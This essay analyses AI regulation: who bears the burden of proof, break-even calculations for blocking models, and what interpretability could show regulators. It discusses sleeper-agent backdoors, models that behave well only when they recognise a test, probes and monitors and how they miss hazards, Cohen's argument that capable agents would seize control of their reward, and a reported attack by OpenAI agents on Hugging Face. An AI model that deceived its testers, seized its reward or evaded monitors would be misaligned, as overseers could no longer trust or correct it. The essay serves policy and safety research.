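The strictest plan here is only a proposal, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) summarises the details. Developers would assess each frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or even a training run if a model reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

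Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. How close depends on whether the rule is drafted so that the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough or the agency has to show that they aren't. An inconclusive test stops the model only in the first case.

Amodei would also make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so 14 days may be too short to learn much about an unfamiliar model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

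Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability. He writes that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In such cases, the injured person normally has to prove the company's fault. Opacity could make that harder, because neither side may be able to explain why the model acted as it did.

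### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Default when little is known about a model | Who must show what | Evidence about internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, full assessment | No release until the developer finds the risks acceptable | The developer justifies its own finding to the AI Office | Evaluators get access where appropriate, but no explanation is required |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | Safe enough to skip some checks | The developer shows that the model is close enough to a reference model | None required |
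| California's SB 53 | Release allowed | The developer publishes its framework and risk summaries | None required |
| US federal framework | Release allowed on paper, but the government may intervene | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| China | Security assessment for some public services, with wider standards planned | The provider, under the existing rules | Not settled for the planned standards |
| Amodei's proposal | Government may block a release or training run | The developer assesses the risks, and official or licensed testers check the model | No separate requirement among the five principles |

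The published rules and Amodei's proposal impose stricter requirements based on a model's computing budget, abilities or intended use, but not its opacity. Tech Policy Press explains that computation appeals to regulators because they can measure it and developers know the figure before training begins. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, because later training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the limit. But regulators have no comparable measure of how well anyone understands a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that people often see interpretability research as having little influence on policy or deployment decisions. Legislators may have left interpretability out of the rules for that reason, and not because they think opacity is harmless.

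Laws are good evidence of what governments will accept, but not of whether they should accept it. The same uncertainty about AI's risks can lead people to favor opposite rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that disclosure rules came first because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Miotti, writing in the same period, wanted to prohibit the most powerful models until developers could show they were safe.

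## Does weak assurance justify "unsafe until shown otherwise"?

Most AI laws let a developer release a model while people still disagree about whether it is safe. Advocates of "unsafe until shown otherwise" would make the developer wait. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an early statement of this position, places the burden of proof on developers at release and for as long as the technology operates. It recommends precaution against threats to human existence, because complete proof is unlikely in some fields. But ignorance alone gives no more reason to call a model dangerous than to call it safe.

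### Why ignorance does not settle the question

In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, a law article on burdens of proof, Solum (1994) distinguishes risk from ignorance. Under risk, people can estimate how likely each outcome is, so they can choose the option with the best expected result. Under ignorance, they have no such estimates. They could treat every possibility as equally likely, choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or choose the one that offers the best possible outcome. Solum finds no conclusive argument for any of these strategies as a general rule.

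Treating possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how people divide them up. If the possibilities are "safe" and "dangerous", each gets 50%. If "dangerous" is split into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through loss of control", each of the three possibilities gets a third, so the estimated chance of danger rises to 67% without any new evidence. Looking only at the worst outcomes would keep every model off the market, and looking only at the best would release them all.

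Courts sometimes settle such cases by asking who caused the uncertainty. Solum imagines a company that routinely shreds its files every two years, and does so a few days before a competitor sues it. Nobody can infer what the files contained, but a court could still presume that evidence the company destroyed unreasonably would have hurt its case. Similarly, developers chose to build models that nobody can read, so perhaps they should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. The analogy is imperfect because the company once had readable files, whereas no developer has ever had a readable version of its model. It fits better when a developer threw away useful evidence it could have kept, such as training records.

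### The break-even point

The usual premise is that releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than blocking a safe one. A short calculation shows how much worse it has to be. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, B the benefit lost by blocking a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Release brings an expected harm of p × H and an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B, while blocking brings neither. Blocking is therefore better when

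p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H)

The break-even point is 1/5, or 20%, if the harm would be four times the benefit (H = 4B), and 1% if it would be 99 times the benefit. In legal terms, this sets the standard of proof. The developer would have to make people at least 80% sure that the model is safe in the first case, and at least 99% sure in the second.

The formula also shows how weak evidence affects a decision. The observer in the earlier example initially assigns a 10% probability to a hidden hazard.

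| Evidence so far | Chance of a hazard | H = 4B (20%) | H = 19B (5%) | H = 99B (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Release | Block | Block |
| Passed an audit that misses 78% of flawed models | 8% | Release | Block | Block |
| Passed an audit that misses 42% | 4.5% | Release | Release | Block |
| Clean record with a 90% chance of exposing the hazard | 1.1% | Release | Release | Block |

The weaker audit changes none of the decisions. When evidence is weak, the choice depends almost entirely on the observer's starting estimate and the stakes. An observer who started at 0.5% would release the model in every column, with or without an audit. Advocates of the strong default therefore need a reason to expect danger in addition to their criticism of the tests.

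They do not need an exact figure. If informed people's estimates ranged from 2% to 15%, they would all favour release at H = 4B and blocking at H = 99B. They would disagree only if the break-even point fell within that range.

### Irreversible harm and costly delay

If people can undo a release, H includes only the damage done before they do. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. If the damage in such a case were a quarter of the benefit, the break-even point would be 80%. Nobody can recall published weights or bring back the dead, so in those cases H has to include all the later consequences. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". That approach is reasonable when society can recover from the first failure.

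Blocking can also be temporary. Suppose waiting a few months forfeits benefits worth D, and investigators then know whether the model is safe. D replaces B in the formula. With H = 4B and D equal to a tenth of B, the break-even point drops from 20% to 2.4%, so even a fairly small chance of danger justifies waiting. But this assumes that investigators learn enough during the delay, and the opacity that makes more time desirable is also a reason to doubt that a few months will be enough. If they learn nothing, the developer faces the same decision as before and has lost D.

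Lives lost to delay count in favor of deployment. Suppose a safe model would save 1,000 people by speeding up drug research, and a dangerous one would kill 99,000. Deploying the model would save lives on average if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. If the safe model would save 10,000, that threshold rises to about 9%.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends giving more weight to worst-case outcomes when comparing the costs and benefits of AI rules. This makes sense for events people tend to overlook, but the extra weight has to apply to blocking a model as well as allowing it. As H grows without limit, the break-even point approaches zero, and the slightest suspicion would justify blocking anything. Blocking can also have terrible outcomes, for example if a safe model would have helped stop a pandemic.

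Kolt also points out that AI developers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company receives 30% of a model's benefits and would pay for 1% of the harm. At H = 99B, the company would break even at about a 23% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for society. It could honestly believe the chance was 15% and still gain, on average, by releasing the model. This is a good reason to let somebody else decide, whether or not the model is opaque.

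### When a burden of proof becomes a ban

If a model is too opaque for anyone to show that it is safe, requiring developers to do so would ban the model until the science improves. Such a rule makes more sense where people already know what a safe product looks like and only have to check that the manufacturer made one. Officials who could not enforce the rule literally might instead accept an enormous file that only large companies can afford to prepare, or proof of something narrow, such as that the model never uses a particular insult.

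Wasil and colleagues suggest limits that require less than absolute proof, but this helps only partly. No test could confirm that a model meets the strictest of these limits, so for those risks their rule might still block every model.

A requirement is useful only if safe models can meet it more easily than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 models are waiting for a decision, and 90 of them are safe.

| Requirement | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Net benefit if H = 4B | Net benefit if H = 99B |
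|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long report that any developer can write | 90 | 10 | 50B | −900B |
| An audit that passes 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones | 81 | 4 | 65B | −315B |
| A full explanation of the network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a report or a full explanation does not help tell the models apart, because all of them can meet the first requirement and none can meet the second. The audit does distinguish between them, and it gives the best result at H = 4B. At H = 99B, however, a ban is better than this audit. Releasing the models that passed would do more good than harm only if the audit missed fewer than about 8% of dangerous models. The best questioning tool in *AuditBench* missed 42%.

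The objection is correct that a requirement nobody can meet is a ban, but a ban is sometimes the best available option. Advocates could add that a ban would give companies a strong reason to invent better tests. This argument is more convincing if companies can see what kind of evidence would lift the ban. But a country that acted alone might leave development to less careful developers elsewhere.

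Miotti openly accepts a ban on the largest models. His proposal would leave most AI development unregulated, but above a "danger threshold" of computing power, developers would have to provide evidence of safety. Above a higher limit, only one international institution could build models. He suggested starting that limit at 10²⁴ calculations, which is a tenth of the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, so ordinary companies could not train any of the models that those laws single out.

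### A ban for one class of agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a narrower ban on "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained to be very good at maximising a reward. If people might withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to take control of the reward and stop anyone from interfering. The paper argues that tests are unlikely to uncover this tendency in the most capable agents, so developers should not build them.

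Michael Cohen explained the problem with testing in a Center for AI Policy podcast recorded in September 2024. Testers cannot safely give such an agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed. They can stage a fake one, but an agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well until it is released. Even if hundreds of papers showed that staged tests work on agents that are fooled by them, researchers could learn nothing from those results about the first agent that recognises the test.

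Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe. He accepts that, until then, it would block some harmless systems. He would exempt models that purely imitate people, because he expects them to be no more capable than the people they imitate. He has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward for its current session, which ends before the door opens. Influencing the outside world would therefore not increase its reward. If that design works as intended, people could have grounds to trust the agent without reading its weights.

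This argument is stronger than a bare appeal to ignorance because it gives a reason to expect danger and a reason why tests would miss it. Its weak point is the assumption that training produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward. In 2024, Cohen said chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, and that their ability came mostly from imitating human text. Companies have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so his exemption for imitators now covers less.

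The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face somewhat resembles the behaviour Cohen predicted, but it happened during a test, so tests can still expose reckless behaviour in current models. Cohen's argument is about agents capable enough to recognise when they are being tested.

### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should apply to large developers, perhaps those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than to particular models. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom changes that way after it leaves the factory. A thief might steal a developer's secret training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security, and inspecting a finished model would reveal neither danger.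 They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" because safety depends on continuous monitoring.

They also warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties in a model if those properties bring extra regulation. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on developers' own research. A presumption of danger might reduce it, since a developer that had not looked would still have to wait.

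Advocates can accept most of this. Wasil and colleagues already count a company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans as evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan say whom to regulate but deliberately leave open how strictly, with options ranging from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear power plants. A strict regulator of developers could still require evidence of safety before each release.

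Ball opposes such a requirement more directly in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted in late 2025. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wanted an equivalent of the FDA for AI, under which companies would have to show independent experts that harms are acceptably small. Ball replied that regulators do not usually ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation officials check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than requiring proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write comparable standards for a system that does almost everything. He also expected established industries to use a powerful regulator to block competition, for instance by demanding that AI cause no job losses.

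Tegmark answered that a regulator can set an overall limit and let companies work out how to meet it. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. They can do this because they know how a reactor's parts fail. Nobody knows this about a neural network's parts, so opacity supports Ball's doubt about whether companies could meet the requirement, but it does not show that they should be free to release a model anyway. Ball agreed that lawsuits cannot deal with the most extreme harms, because the damages from a pandemic, for example, would far exceed what any company could pay.

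### Concentration of power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that licensing could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Developers could satisfy a strict safety rule only by keeping the model inside a company and offering the public a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them. Others would try to steal the model or train their own, and stopping them would require surveillance of ordinary computers. Howard prefers to regulate risky uses, require disclosure and support open models, so that many people can work on defences.

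His objection adds a cost to the break-even formula. Suppose blocking a model costs society C in concentrated power, whether or not the model is safe. Blocking is then better only when

p > (B + C) / (B + H)

With H = 4B and C = B, the break-even point rises from 20% to 40%. If C is as large as H, no probability of danger is high enough to justify blocking. Howard's conclusion follows if licensing could lead to a disaster on the scale of the one it is meant to prevent.

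Wasil and colleagues include an unprecedented concentration of power among the risks that developers should keep below a limit, such as 1 in 1,000. This only partly answers Howard's objection that the regulation itself would concentrate power. The problem is most serious for Miotti's plan, which gives a single institution control of the most advanced AI. Miotti expects democratic oversight to restrain that institution, but preventing abuse would then depend entirely on the oversight working. A licensing rule that several companies can satisfy has a much lower C than a worldwide monopoly.

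Howard also claims that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Howard could count testing a model as using it, but then rules about use would have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories.

### Safety as a property of use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until somebody specifies how people will use it. A phishing email may ask an employee to open a document before a deadline, just as an honest email would. The malicious part is the document, which the model never sees. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so scanners that catch dangerous links and attachments are a better defence. Narayanan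 and Kapoor also want regulators to measure the additional risk a model brings. If people can already do the same damage with existing tools, blocking the model prevents little harm, and H is small.

They are right about this kind of misuse, and opacity hardly matters here. Even someone who understood every weight in the model could not tell from the request whether the document was malicious.

But they make this claim mainly about misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises support him. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in the same exercises, so the difference came from the models. Better isolation would have protected outside systems from both, but a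 customer choosing between them would still want to know which was more likely to take such actions.

### Defaults between release and prohibition

A regulator can choose something between presuming that every model is safe and presuming that every model is dangerous.

| Default | How far opacity supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must produce evidence but need not prove safety | Strongly | A dangerous model might produce the same evidence |
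| Staged release | Strongly, if people can withdraw the model | Early users may not trigger the hazard |
| A burden that rises with capability | Moderately | A model may hide what it can do |
| Trust inherited from a similar model | Opacity mostly counts against it | Similar scores can conceal different behaviour |
| Unsafe until shown otherwise, for every model | Weakly | It also needs high stakes and a reason to expect danger |

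Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, the duty to present evidence, from a burden of persuasion, under which a party loses if its evidence is not convincing enough. A regulator could impose only the burden of production. The developer would have to provide test results, training records and access to the model before release, and the regulator could then stop the release only by giving reasons. Opacity strongly supports this duty, because outsiders cannot make up for missing records by reading the weights, and the developer holds most of the other evidence. Complying is a fairly small burden for the developer of a safe model. Opponents of licensing also accept part of this duty. Howard favours disclosure about how people use AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider some transparency requirements prudent. The regulator still has to ask for evidence that would look different if the model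 were dangerous.

Staged release limits the harm while people gather evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring developers to demonstrate safety could encourage staged release. Suppose the harm H from a dangerous model is 99 times the benefit B of a safe one, and the chance of danger is 3%. That is too high for full release, which breaks even at 1%. A trial with selected users that brings 5% of the benefit and risks 1% of the harm breaks even at 4.8%, so it can go ahead. If the trial has a 90% chance of exposing a hazard that exists, and it exposes none, the chance of danger falls to about 0.3%, which is low enough for full release. But a model that behaves well only because it recognises the trial would also pass. And a developer who shares a model's weights with a small group cannot be sure that they won't spread further.

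A burden of proof that rises with capability is light for developers of weak models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to argue that a model is simply unable to cause serious harm. Once models can cause such harm, developers need other arguments, which *Safety Cases* (2024) groups into control, trustworthiness and deference. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm, a trustworthiness argument is that it would not try, and a deference argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Opacity weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because they depend on what the model is inclined to do. It weakens control arguments less, because they can assume the worst about the model. Opacity is therefore a reason to demand more of developers once they can no longer argue inability, and when that happens depends on how capable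 the model is. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would instead base the rules on how independently an agent operates, which officials may find easier to observe than its abilities.

The EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause lets one model inherit trust from another. Opacity counts against this mainly where the risk lies in a model's behaviour, because even narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour unexpectedly, as it did when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code. Inheriting trust would be safer if researchers could read exactly what had changed between the two models.

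Presuming a model dangerous until its developer shows otherwise is justified when its break-even point is very low and people have a specific reason to expect serious harm. Cohen's long-term planning agents are the best candidates for this presumption, if his account of their incentives is right. Opacity strengthens the case against them because inspectors cannot rule out the danger by reading the model. Opacity does not justify the same presumption about a homework helper whose mistakes a teacher can correct, even if its weights are just as hard to read.

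## What interpretability would have to deliver for approval

Opacity counts against a model because inspectors cannot rule out a hazard by reading it. Better interpretability would weaken that objection, but how much depends on what inspectors could show. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model might want evidence for any of five claims, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. The model has a particular known flaw.
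2. A signal inside the model will give warning if it starts to do something dangerous in use.
3. The developer can predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested.
4. The model contains no dangerous mechanism.
5. An outsider with limited access can confirm all this.

### Finding a flaw and watching for danger

Inspectors can already show that some flaws are present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Standard behavioural tests can miss this fault, but MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations in 2024.

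Warning signals are also in use, and the most practical are simple. A probe, for example, multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled, say, "harmful" and "harmless", and treat a high total as a warning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, a boring technique that "actually work[s]". Probes need so little computation that a company can run one on every reply.

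Even a good probe produces many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations a day are dangerous, and a probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. The probe is still useful, because a slower and more expensive check, such as a second AI model that reads the whole conversation, then has to review about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

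Barez and colleagues describe a more ambitious monitor, which would trace how features influence one another as the model generates a reply. If a feature for explosives activated one for potassium nitrate, and that affected the reply, the monitor would stop the model and call a person. Such a monitor can also flag legitimate reasoning, and a chemistry teacher might set it off. It can fail without any error message, because a feature may stop tracking its concept when users switch to new slang or another language. A regulator could therefore accept a warning signal as evidence for a named hazard if the developer keeps measuring how often the signal misses that hazard in recent real use.

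### Predicting what a model will do

Predicting a model's behaviour is a more demanding standard. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They thought the field still had a long way to go.

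A regulator could measure whether interpretability helps developers predict a model's behaviour. Wasil and colleagues suggest "simulatability tests", in which developers try to predict what their system will do in new situations. To attribute a success to interpretability, the regulator would also need predictions from people who had seen only the model's past outputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that three interpretability tools gave no advantage over reading the conversation in their experiment on naturally occurring odd behaviours.

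The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a much deeper kind of prediction. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, describes the plan. Researchers would find mechanistic explanations of why a network does well in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then use the predictions to train it better. Suppose a model answers accurately in training only because it tells the truth when it believes it is being trained. An explanation that included this condition would let researchers predict that the accuracy will drop in real use, before anybody is misled.

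The plan depends on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls unexpectedly gather on one side of a table, somebody can eventually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the "no coincidence principle". Nobody can yet explain neural networks this way. A researcher can give GPT-5.6 a thousand random maths problems and count how many it solves, but cannot calculate that number from the way the model works. ARC's director thinks that networks differ from other computations only in their complexity, and that this bet is therefore very likely to succeed.

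The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, an automated search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanations. The director thinks this is less than 50% likely, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%.

A regulator cannot rely on a one-in-ten chance of success, but success would provide evidence that no amount of testing can. ARC's bets are also specific enough that their failure would be noticeable. If they fail, the director thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

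### The identical-outputs test

Wasil and colleagues also propose a test of whether inspectors can recognise deception, based on their example of two models with identical outputs. Inspectors could be given 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and asked to separate those that follow instructions from those that do so only when someone seems to be watching. The test uses only cases in which the outputs match, so inspectors who do better than chance must have learned something from the models' internals. Testers would repeat the exercise in different settings and for different dangerous qualities.

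Even while a deceptive model behaves well, it has to work out whether it is being watched, and inspectors should be able to detect that computation. But the measurements of evaluation awareness suggest that a safe model may also track whether it is being watched, so inspectors would have to show that the model's conclusion affects whether it obeys. A model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger could be even harder to identify, because the neurons that respond to the trigger may be inactive when it is absent. Inspectors would then have to find what distinguishes the model from a safe one in its weights.

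Passing such a test would be impressive, but its value as evidence about an individual model depends on the error rates. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for approval and 2% are flawed. An inspection catches 90% of flawed models and clears 95% of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound models | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Of the 933 models that pass, 2 are flawed, or about 1 in 466. Because most of the flagged models are sound, a flagged model should get a closer inspection rather than an automatic refusal.

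An inspection that lowers the chance of a flaw from 1 in 50 to 1 in 466 is good enough for some decisions. If a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the break-even chance is 1%, so this inspection would turn a refusal into an approval. But 1 in 466 is still far above 1 in 100,000, the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for the gravest risks. To meet that limit, the inspection would have to catch about 99.95% of flawed models.

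By the rule of three, confirming that catch rate would require inspectors to examine about 6,400 flawed models without missing one, whereas *AuditBench* had 56. Flaws planted for the test would also have to be as hard to find as natural ones.

Inspection does not have to meet Wasil and colleagues' limit alone, though, because the limit applies to catastrophes and not every flawed model would cause one. If other safeguards prevented a catastrophe in 99 out of 100 cases where a flawed model passed inspection, catching about 95.3% of flawed models would be enough. This assumes that the safeguards do not fail on exactly the models that inspectors miss.

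Careful development can also help by making flaws rarer. The 2% in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 0.1%, a model that passed the original inspection would have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being flawed.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have neglected this part of a safety case. They write that too many proposed cases treat a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. Aerospace engineers justify confidence in an engine by the decisions they made throughout its development, as well as by testing it. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to present evidence from the whole life of a system, including how they trained it. That evidence would give a regulator some basis for choosing a starting figure, which the inspection alone cannot provide.

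### "None found" and "none exists"

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding "there is no deception circuit" from "we found no deception circuit". Suppose inspectors estimate a 2% chance that a network contains a deceptive mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the network's computation. If they can reliably examine 30% of that computation and find nothing, the chance falls only to 1.4%. Barez and colleagues recommend that inspectors state exactly what they examined, for example the 10% of connections with the highest estimated influence.

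Inspectors can also misunderstand the part they have examined. A network may have a backup route to the same behaviour, which takes over when researchers remove the one they know about. Even careful explanations have needed correction. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks trained on group operations work. These operations are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a square. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. These networks do only one kind of algebra, while a frontier model does a great many other things.

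Inspectors who use sparse autoencoders are partly studying a second network that imitates the original model. Because two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods, the original may contain a mechanism that the imitation lacks.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that making credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a "largely unsolved" problem, even when the model's weights are public. But they also argue that without interpretability nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve, and that black-box testing may not be enough to find hidden backdoors. If they are right on both points, interpretability is the method regulators most need, but it cannot yet reliably rule out dangerous mechanisms.

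An outside inspector has to trust the developer as well. A company could show the inspector one set of weights and serve its customers with another, or hand over activations only from harmless conversations. Letting the inspector take the weights away would solve some of this but could expose them to theft. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, calls for secure facilities where auditors could evaluate a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

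Companies can make some of this easier by changing their own rules. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer can find weak arguments by reading a report, but needs access to the model to confirm claims about its internals.

Some claims about a model are harder for outsiders to confirm than others. An outsider can confirm a known trigger with a single prompt, but confirming that no trigger exists may take more access than any company has offered.

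### Amodei's scan and Nanda's portfolio

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the goal to a medical MRI scan. He imagines a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems with further training, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

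Amodei feared that AI would advance faster than interpretability. Even so, he opposed a law requiring scans of models at that stage, because it was unclear what such a law should require of companies. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

There has been progress since 2024, when Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which mechanistic interpretability had meaningfully strengthened an argument that a model was safe. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic described interpretability methods as an important part of its alignment assessments. But the 2027 aim still looks distant. In the auditing game with a hidden aim, an AI auditor using Anthropic's newest tool succeeded in at most 15% of runs when it had no access to the training data.

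A developer who retrains a model until an interpretability scan comes back clean may have removed the problem, or may have taught the model to represent it in a way the scan does not detect. Barez and colleagues worry about such an arms race between inspectors and models. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for a final check.

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that people who held this view were right about the flaws of behavioural tests but overlooked equally serious flaws in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Networks may also contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the parts that people can explain. He asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model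 would be enough to rule out deception. If a deceptive mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, someone would have to understand about 99.95% of it, and find no such mechanism, to lower the probability of deception from 2% to 1 in 100,000.

Nanda still wants interpretability to be part of a portfolio of methods, as he put it in his interview with 80,000 Hours. An imperfect probe is worth having if it catches some of the cases that other checks miss. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where shifting a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. He was also unsure what would happen if many capable AI systems took up the research, and ARC is already hiring someone to automate its own research.

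Amodei and Nanda could both be right. An inspection that caught 90% of flaws would achieve Anthropic's aim of detecting most problems, but it would not give the reliability that Nanda doubts is achievable, which he tentatively put at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore meet its 2027 aim and still be unable to show a regulator that its riskiest models are safe.

### Seeing an error and correcting it

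A regulator who learns of a flaw will usually want the developer to repair it, which may be harder than finding it. When Basu and colleagues tested a small model on short patient cases, a simple detector could identify the cases that involved a hazard from the model's activations, but the best method of using that information corrected only 24% of the cases where the model had missed a hazard.

The same researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to be readable. It passes its calculations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a person can inspect and change. Switching off the 20 concepts most relevant to each case corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Switching off concepts at random corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the labels gave the researchers no useful control over the answers.

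Other repairs have worked better. Barez and colleagues report that early methods for editing a fact in a model's weights damaged its other abilities, but that recent methods have largely reduced the damage. Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while a model was running, so retraining might have worked. But their results are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a flaw as proof that the developer can fix it. The developer should have to show that the error is gone, that other answers are no worse, and that a random change of the same size would not have done as well.

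### Whether the decision-maker understands

Even if the inspectors do everything well and write it up in a safety case, the official who signs the approval may not understand it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely because companies are under pressure to release models quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if no person has understood them.

Their remedy is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which decision-makers argue that they understand enough to decide. It covers the decision, its framing, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. Decision-makers must show that they can explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these.

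An examiner could test whether an official understands the argument or has only read its conclusion by asking, for instance, what would happen to the 1 in 466 figure if the inspection caught only 60% of flawed models instead of 90%. An official who understands the argument should see that the chance of a flaw rises about fourfold, to 1 in 117.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its machines. Having to justify their understanding led them to change the system's design as well as the safety case. They devised tests for the decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from rehearsed answers. The method is still useful for opaque models because it requires decision-makers to understand the evidence and its gaps, which they can do without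 being able to interpret the network.

### How the default could change

Regulators do not need to wait for complete understanding before they relax a strict default. Each kind of evidence justifies a different change.

| What inspectors can show | What a regulator could reasonably do |
|---|---|
| A particular flaw is present | Refuse approval until a repair has passed tests, but give only modest credit for a search that finds nothing |
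| A signal gives reliable warning of a named hazard | Allow a staged release if people can act on the warning in time |
| The developer can predict behaviour in untested situations | Approve new uses of the kind it has predicted well, without a full trial of each |
| No mechanism for a named hazard exists | Stop presuming the model dangerous with respect to that hazard |
| An outsider can confirm the evidence | Rely on it even when the developer would profit from exaggerating |

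At present, regulators could make the first change for many flaws and the second for some hazards, but they have little basis for making the other three for frontier models. An approval would also have to lapse when the developer retrains the model, unless inspectors can show that their findings still hold.

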